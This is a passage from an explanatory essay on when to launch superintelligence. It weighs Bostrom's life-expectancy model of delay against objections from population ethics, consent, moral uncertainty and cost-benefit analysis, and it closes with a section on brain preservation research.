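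In that reply, he explains why he doesn't expect a breakthrough soon, but he doesn't put a probability on one. That omission matters especially to anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade. If people could get those cures from AI without launching superintelligence, the case for hurrying the launch would be much weaker. Brain preservation could also weaken it, by giving people who die during the wait some chance of benefiting later.

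### A gamble for everyone, or the certain death of some

Charles Harding, who commented on the paper online, noticed that Bostrom's p can stand for the expected share of people whom the launch kills. In the 50% case, the model is therefore indifferent between two deals:

- Everyone faces a 32% chance of dying together, and otherwise everyone gets a very long life.
- The launch certainly kills 32% of people, and the rest get a very long life.

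Harding thinks almost everyone would call the second deal horrible. But anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants and carry on what people value. He argues that if the better deal is horrible, it makes little sense to calculate the best time to accept the worse one.

Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. Harding granted that he had overlooked inequality, but did not think that taking it into account saved the model.

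Bostrom is right to distinguish killing from taking a risk. A surgeon may offer a hundred patients an operation that carries a 3% risk of death, but may not kill three of them to cure the other ninety-seven. In the first case, each patient runs the risk for their own benefit. So the second of Harding's deals can be horrible for a reason that doesn't apply to the first, even if the second leads to a better outcome. The comparison with surgery only partly supports Bostrom, though, because patients can refuse an operation and nobody could opt out of a launch.

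Harding is right that expected years of life leave out something important about extinction. Jones admits a similar limitation in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad because each person's risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, likewise singles out the exclusive focus on people alive today as the most striking feature of Bostrom's paper.

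### Would the launch ever come?

Harding also worried that people who followed the model might always end up waiting. Suppose the recommended delay is three years. A year later, the people then alive still have 40 years left on average, so the recommended delay might again be three years, and the same the year after.

In the basic model this does not happen, because the risk is lower each time. After s years of safety work the starting risk is p₀e^(−rs), and putting that into the formula gives

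(1/r) × ln[p₀e^(−rs)(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] = t* − s

If the risk is 50% today, the best wait is 8.8 years. A year from now, the risk is 47.5% and the best wait is 7.8 years, so the launch date does not change. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), about 32%. This threshold stays the same as people die and others are born, provided that the hazards and the rate of safety progress do not change.

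The launch could still be postponed repeatedly if safety work kept falling short of forecasts. If the risk was still 50% after a year, but researchers still expected it to fall by 5% a year from then on, the best wait would again be 8.8 years, and the same mistake could recur indefinitely. Researchers could avoid this by revising their forecast. Once people accept that the risk isn't falling, the basic model favours launching immediately at 50% risk, while the version with 3% discounting and no improvement in the quality of life favours giving up on the launch.

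Bostrom describes two other ways that delay could continue forever. People who have resolved to take a frightening step may still put it off whenever it becomes imminent. Or the decision may always belong to people who are neither old nor ill. They can wait for decades, and by the time they can't, younger people with the same reason for delay may have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but thinks it could happen if a single body controlled the timing worldwide.

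### From a launch date to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The models assume that one decision-maker can set the launch date, but nobody fully controls it, and trying to delay it may have other effects. A pause could push development into the military or into less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

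These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. The developer would use its lead to take extra precautions, which requires no new regulator, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military work or remain in force after it was no longer needed. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be harder to evade, which would also make it the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

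## May people alive today put future generations at risk to save themselves?

People alive today could extend their own lives in two ways that might prevent future people from being born. They could launch a dangerous AI that might give them centuries of life or might kill everyone, leaving nobody to have children. Or they could live for centuries on a planet with limited room and have fewer children. Humanity would then survive, but fewer people would be born. Having fewer children is much easier to justify, because it kills nobody.

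### Longer lives, fewer births

In a 1991 essay on ageing research, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued against developing a hypothetical drug that slows ageing from middle age onwards, so that people live to about 150 instead of 75. In their extra years they are about as healthy as people in their sixties and seventies are now, and life has lost some of its freshness, so they are happy but a little less so than before. Singer also assumes that resources are limited, and that only half as many people can be born if everyone lives twice as long.

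Suppose that ten billion people are alive at any time, that each of a person's first 75 years contains one unit of wellbeing, and that each later year contains 0.8. Over 150 years, the totals are:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People who live | 20 billion | 10 billion |
| Wellbeing in each life | 75 | 135 |
| Total wellbeing | 1,500 billion | 1,350 billion |

In the world with the drug, everyone has a better life than anyone in the world without it, but total wellbeing is 10% lower. Singer added up the wellbeing of everyone who would ever live, so he recommended stopping the research. If he is right, delaying AI's cures could even be good on the total view, since new people would take the places of those who died.

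The result depends on the later years being worse. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, replies that people are on average happiest late in life, and that the happiest people would be the most likely to take the drug. If each later year contained 1.1 units instead of 0.8, the world with the drug would have the higher total, 1,575 billion units. Walker's evidence comes from people with lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about life at 130. But the medicine that Bostrom expects from superintelligence would restore youthful health, which removes one of Singer's two reasons for thinking that later years would be worse. If all years were equally good, the totals would be equal, and on the total view one life of 150 years would be as good as two of 75.

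Singer's assumption about births is also open to doubt. *Aging research and population ethics* argues that longer lives need not reduce the number of births and could even raise it. Others worry instead that societies would fail to limit births, and conclude that radical life extension is wrong. Davis rejects that argument in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*.

The philosopher Russell Blackford accepts all of Singer's facts but rejects his conclusion. In *Double your life span* (2007), he points out that everyone who takes the drug is better off, unlike in overfishing, where each person acts sensibly but all of them end up worse off. If the drug leaves nobody to feel sorry for, Blackford sees no reason for a duty to stop it. In a later summary published by IEET (2009), an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, he agrees that future generations count, but thinks concern for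 them should aim for lives that are as fortunate as possible rather than the largest sum of happiness.

Taken alone, that aim also has a strange result, since it would favour a world with one supremely fortunate person over a world of ten billion slightly less fortunate people. Blackford can avoid this because he thinks people also value knowledge, art and complex cultures for their own sake, and those need a population. *More Kids, Please* (2010) objects to an earlier step, saying that Singer and Blackford are both too quick to assume that 150 years with one child is a better life than 75 years with two.

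Many people share Blackford's preference for longer lives. Arrhenius's *Life Extension versus Replacement* describes a widespread opinion that extending happy lives is better than creating new ones even when total wellbeing is the same, and perhaps even when it is lower. One theory that seems to support this opinion is *critical-level utilitarianism*, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. In the example above, the world with the drug is better if that level is higher than 15 units. But the theory also implies that, with the level at 15, a child who lived happily and died at fourteen would have made the world worse by existing.

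MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think that a society is better if the same amount of life is divided among fewer people, and concludes that countries like Britain and the United States should not spend health money on extending the normal lifespan. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the way doctors treat an 85-year-old with pneumonia without asking whether a new baby could have those years instead. Singer seems to have become more open to longer lives. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?*, Singer (2012) told readers whose first choice for medical research was a cure for cancer to reconsider, and introduced them to Aubrey de Grey, a scientist who wants to treat ageing itself.

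### Does anyone have a claim to be born?

Blackford's defence works because the drug makes nobody worse off, whereas a launch that might kill everyone could harm people. But the people it would kill are alive now. If they would accept the risk for their own sakes, the remaining objection seems to be that their descendants would never exist, and the case for permitting the gamble is that people who are never born have no complaint.

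Elizabeth Finneron-Burns develops this thought in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She relies on T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Their objections must be about what the act would do to somebody. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent many people from existing.
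- It would end intelligent life and civilisation.
- It could bring existing people pain or an early death.
- It could bring them grief or despair.

On her account, only the last two can make extinction wrong, because only they are objections that an actual person could raise. If everyone freely chose not to have children and lived out their lives contentedly, nobody would be wronged.

This permission is narrower than it may look, because a failed launch would kill eight billion people, and each of them could object to a principle that allowed it. Whether their objection is reasonable depends on the alternatives. If waiting a year raised the chance of success from 80% to 81%, the healthy 20-year-old in the earlier example would gain about 13 expected years by waiting, and the 80-year-old would lose about 43. Scanlon's theory compares individual objections without adding them up. If it measures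 them by expected years of life, the 80-year-old's objection to waiting is the strongest, and humanity should launch now even if most people would do better to wait.

This result is surprising for a theory meant to protect individuals, and a contractualist has ways to resist it. One way is to judge the policy by its possible outcomes as well as by each person's prospects beforehand. If the launch fails, the 20-year-old loses a whole adult life, and could have had a much better chance of keeping it. Contractualists disagree about which method is right. Either way, the theory gives no weight to the absence of later generations, which many people think is most of what would be bad about extinction.

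### If nobody came after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also uses the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile but nobody dies early.

Scheffler conjectures that most people in these situations would find much of what they do less worth doing. A cancer researcher whose work might take decades to help anyone would have an obvious reason to stop. He thinks scholarship, art and political reform would also seem less worthwhile, and perhaps even ordinary pleasures would. Knowing that we and everyone we love will die doesn't usually stop us from caring about our work. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to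 us than our own.

Two philosophers who reply in the same book are unconvinced. Harry Frankfurt thinks a great deal would still matter, since people would go on enjoying music and friendship and wanting relief from pain. Susan Wolf points out that humanity will end some day anyway. If that doesn't make today's projects pointless, it's unclear why an earlier end should. Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about human psychology, and people would probably react in very different ways.

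Even a modest version of this argument is relevant to AI. It rests on what people care about now, because if an AI launch killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would be left to despair afterward. Someone who has spent forty years restoring a forest wants the forest to outlast them, and extinction would defeat that wish whether or not they lived to see it. So living people have reasons of their own to avoid extinction, beyond their wish not to die in it. These reasons don't count against longer lives with fewer births, because there would still be people to look after the forest.

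### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick defends the procreation asymmetry and denies that we have reason to create people merely because they would be happy, but he still thinks we have strong reason to prevent extinction. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable in this way is to help it continue. People think this way about languages and animal species. Someone can want tigers to survive without thinking the world should contain as many of them as possible.

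This view explains why extinction could be a terrible loss even though a couple who have no children do nothing wrong. It also treats the two ways of favouring the living very differently. On this view, halving the number of births does little or no harm because humanity still exists, whereas a failed launch destroys humanity, which is what has value.

It is hard to decide how much weight this consideration deserves. People value the paintings in a museum for their own sake, but in a fire they carry out the visitors first. Almost nobody would let a million people die to save a language. Humanity may be worth far more than any language, but a government can't use Frick's argument to work out how many cancer deaths it may allow in order to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The argument does show that a government can think the number is above zero without accepting the total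 view.

### What earlier generations are owed

Another argument concerns what we owe past generations. In 1790, Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. In "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard use a similar idea against the claim that a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong nobody. Earlier generations gave up comfort, and sometimes their lives, for posterity. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing extinction would wrong those people by taking away much of the moral worth of their sacrifices.

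Anyone who agrees with Epicurus that nothing can be bad for the dead will reject this argument, but people who keep a promise to a dying friend after the friend's death already accept something like it. A better objection is that the dead wanted more than one thing. The people who built hospitals and developed vaccines wanted their descendants to be free of disease, and they might have been dismayed to see a cure delayed. These wishes conflict only up to a point, because a late cure still honours the work that went into it, while extinction would defeat every hope earlier generations had for the future.

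### Is it selfish to count only the living?

Bostrom's 2026 paper started an argument about this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper combined a person-affecting view with a very thin idea of what is good for people. It counted years of life and their quality, he argued, but ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. He also said that the paper's comparison of AI to risky surgery left out the patient's own preferences, as if a utilitarian planner would decide when to operate.

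Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, was much harsher. He compared the paper to advice for someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do so, and called that outlook "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also proposed a test much like Scheffler's, which is to ask elected politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. He expected almost all of them to call it a catastrophe.

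Bostrom answered that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what each part implied. He also denied that it was remote from real politics, since governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" was a less bad description of what they do than "benefit all possible future people". Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He had no objection to exploring a theory, but thought the paper repeatedly moved from "if you hold this view" to unconditional advice.

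Lukas Gloor defended person-affecting views against the charge of selfishness. He said that many people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold them, and that it isn't obvious that creating happy people is the altruistic thing to do while others are suffering. He thought Kulveit's criticism was fairer, and suggested how a person-affecting view could accommodate it. If the view gives weight to people's goals as well as their experiences, then Habryka's strong desire for humanity to survive counts in favor of its survival. Gloor did not want to hurry AI himself. His own ethics gives priority to preventing suffering, and he disagreed with the paper's conclusions. Habryka then clarified that he had meant only the version that counts nothing but wellbeing.

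Comparing even that version to a selfish killer is unfair, because Bostrom's model gives equal weight to eight billion lives rather than counting only one. But Habryka is right that if only the wellbeing of people alive today mattered, nothing would be wrong with a painless extinction after they had all died.

Gloor's suggestion can be put into Bostrom's basic model. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as L extra years of their own life. A launch after t years then carries an additional expected loss of L × p₀e^(−rt) for each of them. The loss counts even for people who have died by then, since their wish was about what would happen after them. If a launch today has a 50% risk, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, the best waits are:

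| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 100 years of their own life | 10 years | 30% |
| 1,400 years of their own life | 24.5 years | 14% |

A mild wish for humanity to continue therefore changes little, because people already have a strong interest in not being killed. A wish as strong as the desire for 1,400 years of life nearly triples the wait. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences but thought they belonged in a separate study of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside.

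### Who has to agree?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the bigger omission is consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström writes that AI companies have asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

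Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not state his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time, because if each new model carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

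In medicine, consent means each patient can refuse, but Häggström explains why this does not carry over to a technology that affects everyone. If any person could veto a large project, none would go ahead, and the progress that made people rich would have stopped long ago. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks the term "informed consent" is wrong for any arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

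In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a blanket ban, which he says even he might find "a bit much". He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, though Bostrom did discuss it in his answer to Kulveit. Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. He added that the process that settles AI's future will probably not be the most legitimate one, so what matters in practice is how people can nudge it.

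Majority consent would be much better than none, but problems would remain. If 60% of the world voted to launch, the other 40%, more than three billion people, would face a risk of death they had rejected. About 30% of people are under 18 and would presumably have no vote, although they have the most years to lose. People not yet born can't vote either. Whether that matters depends on the dispute about their claims, which a vote can't settle.

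The same difficulty arises if the majority votes to wait, because a woman with terminal cancer can't opt out of a worldwide pause any more than a healthy man can opt out of a launch. Häggström treats the launch as the act that needs permission, which is reasonable if killing people is worse than failing to save them. Someone who thinks a compulsory pause also harms people could ask why it doesn't need their consent too. Waiting has the advantage that voters can end a pause the following year but can't undo a launch that goes wrong, although the woman with cancer may die before a second vote.

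### What people say they want

Häggström guesses that ordinary people, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would think the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. One of his readers replied that he would happily accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. Häggström conceded that his own evidence was anecdotal.

There is better evidence about how bad people think extinction is. In "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes from an example of Derek Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most agreed that extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Fewer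 than a quarter chose the step to extinction. Most people seemed to be thinking about the deaths themselves, and the first step kills more people.

Their answers changed with the question. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, over 40% thought the step to extinction was the worse one. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a future much better than the present, about three-quarters thought so. A participant in the LessWrong argument cited this research as evidence that most people don't care much about humanity's distant future. The research supports that claim only when the question leaves the future vague. Those who want to hurry AI promise a future without disease or ageing, and when people have a wonderful future in mind, most think extinction is uniquely bad.

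Polls about AI itself show little support for developing it quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of adults in Britain favoured a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans. Campaigners paid for both polls and chose what to ask, so the results call for some caution, although the majorities are large.

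The 64% combines people who want superintelligence once it is safe with people who never want it. For someone who is ill, the first position means a late cure and the second means none. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) separates the options better. Respondents were asked whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. But the question was framed as what should be done about the risks of advanced AI, with no mention of cures, and respondents had earlier been asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade or two.

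None of these questions offered people longer lives in return for the risk. People who want superintelligence proven safe may not have considered whether a parent with Alzheimer's would live to see the proof, or that their grandchildren would die in a failed launch or never be born. A poll testing Häggström's guess would have to state the chance of extinction, the number of extra years on offer, and how long a safer launch would take.

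## What if both living and future people count?

If future people count even a little, the best time to launch superintelligence can be decades later than the best time for people alive today. Few people think that only the living matter or that future people always come first. Most would refuse to let a parent die of cancer to cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, yet would still see harm in extinction even if everyone alive had died happy. They therefore have to decide how much weight to give each group.

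### Adding future people to the launch model

Bostrom's launch model counts only people alive today. The extension below is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom's paper. If E(t) is the life expectancy of living people when the launch comes t years from now, and P(t) is the risk at launch, the best date is the one that maximises

E(t) + F × (1 − P(t))

F is the moral weight of all future lives combined, measured in life-years per living person. At F = 1,400, future people together count as much as the 1,400 years that each living person could expect after a good launch.

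In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, living people do best with a wait of 8.8 years. At that point, another year of safety work would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. At F = 1,400, that adds about 22 life-years per living person to the value of the future, so waiting longer is better. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + F × m₁ × r × e^(m₀t))

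When F is zero, this gives the same 32% threshold as before. A larger F lowers the threshold. A longer wait also lowers it, because as people alive today die, fewer of them remain who could lose by waiting.

| F | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 1,400 | 24.5 years | 14% | 669 years |
| 14,000 | 90 years | 0.5% | 182 years |

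The first two waits are the same as the earlier ones for living people who want humanity to survive. But here future people count in their own right, whether or not anyone alive cares about them. In the last row, the launch is very safe, but almost everyone now alive would miss its benefits.

F could be about a million if humanity lasts another million years at roughly its present size, as Greaves and Ord (2017) suppose in an example in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*. There would then be a million future life-years for each living person, and counting them all in full makes the best wait about 250 years. On that assumption, someone with an F of 1,400 gives a future life-year about one seven-hundredth of the weight of a present one.

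The longest waits depend on the assumption that the future is safe until the launch. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century. If future people face risk at that rate until a good launch removes it, the 90-year wait shrinks to about 70 years, and the 250-year wait to about 86.

If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching now is best for any F below 1,320. Above that, waiting indefinitely is best, because once everyone alive today has died, nobody in the model loses by waiting, and even tiny gains in safety justify another year. But people born during the wait would also grow old and die without the cures, and the extra term doesn't include their loss.

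### Unsure which view is right

Some people give future lives less weight because they think those lives matter less. Others suspect that either the total view or a person-affecting view is correct, but don't know which. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty* and disagree about how to act on it.

The simplest policy is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be right, but the answer then depends on how finely one divides the views. Someone who gives 60% credence to person-affecting views and 40% to the total view would launch for the sake of the living. If they then noticed that their 60% was split evenly between four versions, each version would have only 15%, so they would follow the total view and wait for centuries.

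Greaves and Ord examine a different policy, maximising *expected moral value*. This means multiplying an option's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct, then adding up the results. People treat ordinary risks in much the same way. A cyclist locks a bike even if nobody is likely to steal it, because losing it would be far worse than having to turn a key.

In Greaves and Ord's example, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice is a net loss on the person-affecting view, which counts only the living, but a net gain on the total view, and the gain is 99 times the loss. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view should therefore make the sacrifice. The more people the future might hold, the less credence in the total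 view is needed to justify it.

The same reasoning strongly favours slowing AI if the delay makes the launch safer. Suppose a launch today had only a 5% risk, and a year of safety work would cut it to 4.75%. In Bostrom's model, waiting that year lowers the life expectancy of the living by about 28 years, so launching now is better for them. But if F is a million on the total view, the wait adds 2,500 life-years per living person to the expected future. A credence of just over 1% in the total view is then enough to justify waiting.

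Critics call this *fanaticism*, because a view that someone thinks is almost certainly false can end up determining their decisions. It is a version of the complaint that huge numbers outweigh the interests of the living. Greaves and Ord agree that some cases are absurd, such as handing over a wallet because a mugger claims to have magic powers and promises an astronomically large reward. They think guarding against extinction is more like insuring a house, because the total view has serious defenders and an honest inquirer should probably give it at least a 1% chance of being true. They also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of their result.

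A more damaging objection concerns how to compare value across the two views. The 1% figure depends on the assumption that a year of a living person's life has the same value on both views, which differ only about whether future people's years count too. This assumption is natural, but neither view requires it. Some philosophers would instead rescale the views to give them equal influence, and Greaves and Ord find that it is then unclear whether the total view still outweighs the other.

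The result also depends on which other views receive some credence. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with person-affecting views that ignore future people completely. A view that ignores future happiness but counts future misery is harder to outweigh, because a longer future strengthens its case for extinction. On critical-level views, a future full of mediocre lives could be worse than none, so enough credence in those views could reverse the advice.

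### A parliament of moral views

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops another approach, which Bostrom (2009) suggested as a rough metaphor. A person who is unsure what is right imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions instead of ignoring everyone else.

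Delegates for the living would want to launch superintelligence in about nine years, and delegates for the total view would want to wait about 250. They could all agree to spend more on safety research, and perhaps to let specialised medical AI go ahead while delaying superintelligence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining precise with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, they measure how much each view gains compared with what would happen if talks failed. They raise each gain to the power of the credence given to that view, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product.

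As another illustration, the next table applies both this formula and expected moral value to the example with a 50% risk. It sets F at a million on the total view. For the bargaining, it measures each view's gains relative to the other view's preferred date.

| Credence in the total view | Best wait by expected moral value | Best wait by bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 164 years | 17 years |
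| 50% | 226 years | 34 years |

Bargaining gives much shorter waits because a view's influence doesn't increase with how much is at stake under it. Giving the total view 1% credence adds only about two years to the wait that is best for people alive today.

These numbers depend heavily on what happens if the talks fail, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit is unclear for moral views. If failure means an immediate launch, the 34 years in the last row become about 12, because the delegates for the living will reject any date that is worse for them than launching now. Parties to a real negotiation can find out what happens when they walk away, but when the bargaining is between one person's moral views, somebody has to choose the fallback, and that choice can matter as much as the credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version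 of maximising expected value.

Newberry and Ord describe other faults. The delegates' preferences among three options can be circular, as majority preferences can in ordinary voting. The parliament can also ignore how much a decision matters to each view's delegates. If it decides the pace of AI separately from everything else, the total view's delegates can't give up smaller issues in return for more influence on the one they care about most. Deciding everything together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

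Bargaining still has defenders. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with a donor torn between funding deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home. They think she should split her money in proportion to her credence in the view behind each. A government could divide a research budget between cures and AI safety in this way, but it can't divide the decision to launch a superintelligence.

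A compromise can also be worse than either side's plan. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another as a flood approaches. Fully blocking either shaft saves the animals in it, but partly blocking both saves none. A weakly enforced pause on AI could fail similarly, delaying cures for the living while development moves to places where developers are less careful. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore want the final outcome to be settled by bargaining between the views, rather than simply by letting each view direct its own share of the resources.

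### What the living would pay for their own safety

Governments can do a lot to prevent catastrophes without deciding how much future people count. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of the living alone justify spending far more than governments do now. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

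They propose a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring water for new pathogens, and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if nobody else counts.

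Shulman and Thornley think the usual argument from future generations would justify policies that are too extreme. If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices now for tiny cuts in risk. One of their examples is paying researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk. They warn that very cautious regulation could also deprive living people of cures for diseases. They expect voters to reject such a programme, and think governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

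That argument supports some ways of slowing AI. Shulman and Thornley say that preventing an AI disaster probably requires cautious deployment, with time for proper engineering and testing. A delay passes their test if it makes the living safer overall, but it may cost far more than their other measures, which come to $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American. If AI would have prevented every death, a one-year delay gives the average person a 0.75% chance of dying for lack of it. At $7 million per life, that costs $52,500 per person. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the cost is still $5,250.

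This kind of analysis counts every death equally, so to be worthwhile, a year's delay must cut the risk of a fatal launch by at least 0.75 percentage points if AI would have prevented all deaths that year, or 0.075 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. Cutting the risk from 50% to 47.5% is easily enough. Cutting it from 5% to 4.75% is enough only if AI would have prevented fewer than about a third of that year's deaths.

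Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future. They reason that the cheapest and most effective measures come first, and that each makes the next less useful. This reasoning is plausible for spending, but it doesn't apply to delay. In the launch model, the launch date that is best for living people leaves a 32% risk of extinction. Waiting 90 years lowers that risk to 0.5%, which benefits future people at the expense of the living.

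Cost-benefit analysis can give future people some weight if living people are willing to pay to help them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. One could similarly ask people how long a delay in new cures they would accept for the sake of humanity's survival. But a delay would burden people less equally than a $5 tax, since most of the harm would fall on those who die during it.

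## Can a dying person's brain be preserved well enough to keep the person?

*Brain preservation* means fixing or cooling a brain at or near death so that its structure lasts. It might give some people who die before AI's cures arrive a chance to benefit from them later. Researchers can now preserve the wiring of a pig's brain in fine detail, even when they start several minutes after its heart has stopped. They have not yet shown the same quality in a whole human brain, and nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved mammal.

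### What has to survive

A person's memories can survive even when brain cells stop signaling to one another. In *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation during an operation, and the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes in this state, according to *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review by some of the same researchers, reports that some avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories and personalities.

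Long-term memory must therefore depend on something that lasts while the brain is silent. Most neuroscientists think this is mainly the pattern and strength of the synapses, the junctions where one brain cell passes signals to another. In 2012 researchers labelled some of the cells in a mouse's hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, and made the mouse recall a particular memory by stimulating those cells with light. Other researchers have since erased memories and created artificial ones. Drugs that stop the brain from making new proteins can prevent a memory from forming, but they don't affect recall when given six days or more after training. *What are memories made of?* (2025), by the same three authors, reviews these experiments.

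These researchers also advocate preservation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, has written a book in favour of it. Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and founded Tomorrow Bio, a cryonics company. Andrew McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon with Jordan Sparks, who founded the provider Sparks Brain Preservation.

It is less clear how much detail must survive. Memories might also depend on the number of receptors at each synapse, on the channels that make a cell easier or harder to excite, or on the insulation around nerve fibres. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the problem with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists don't agree on which feature of a synapse, if any, plays the equivalent role in memory.

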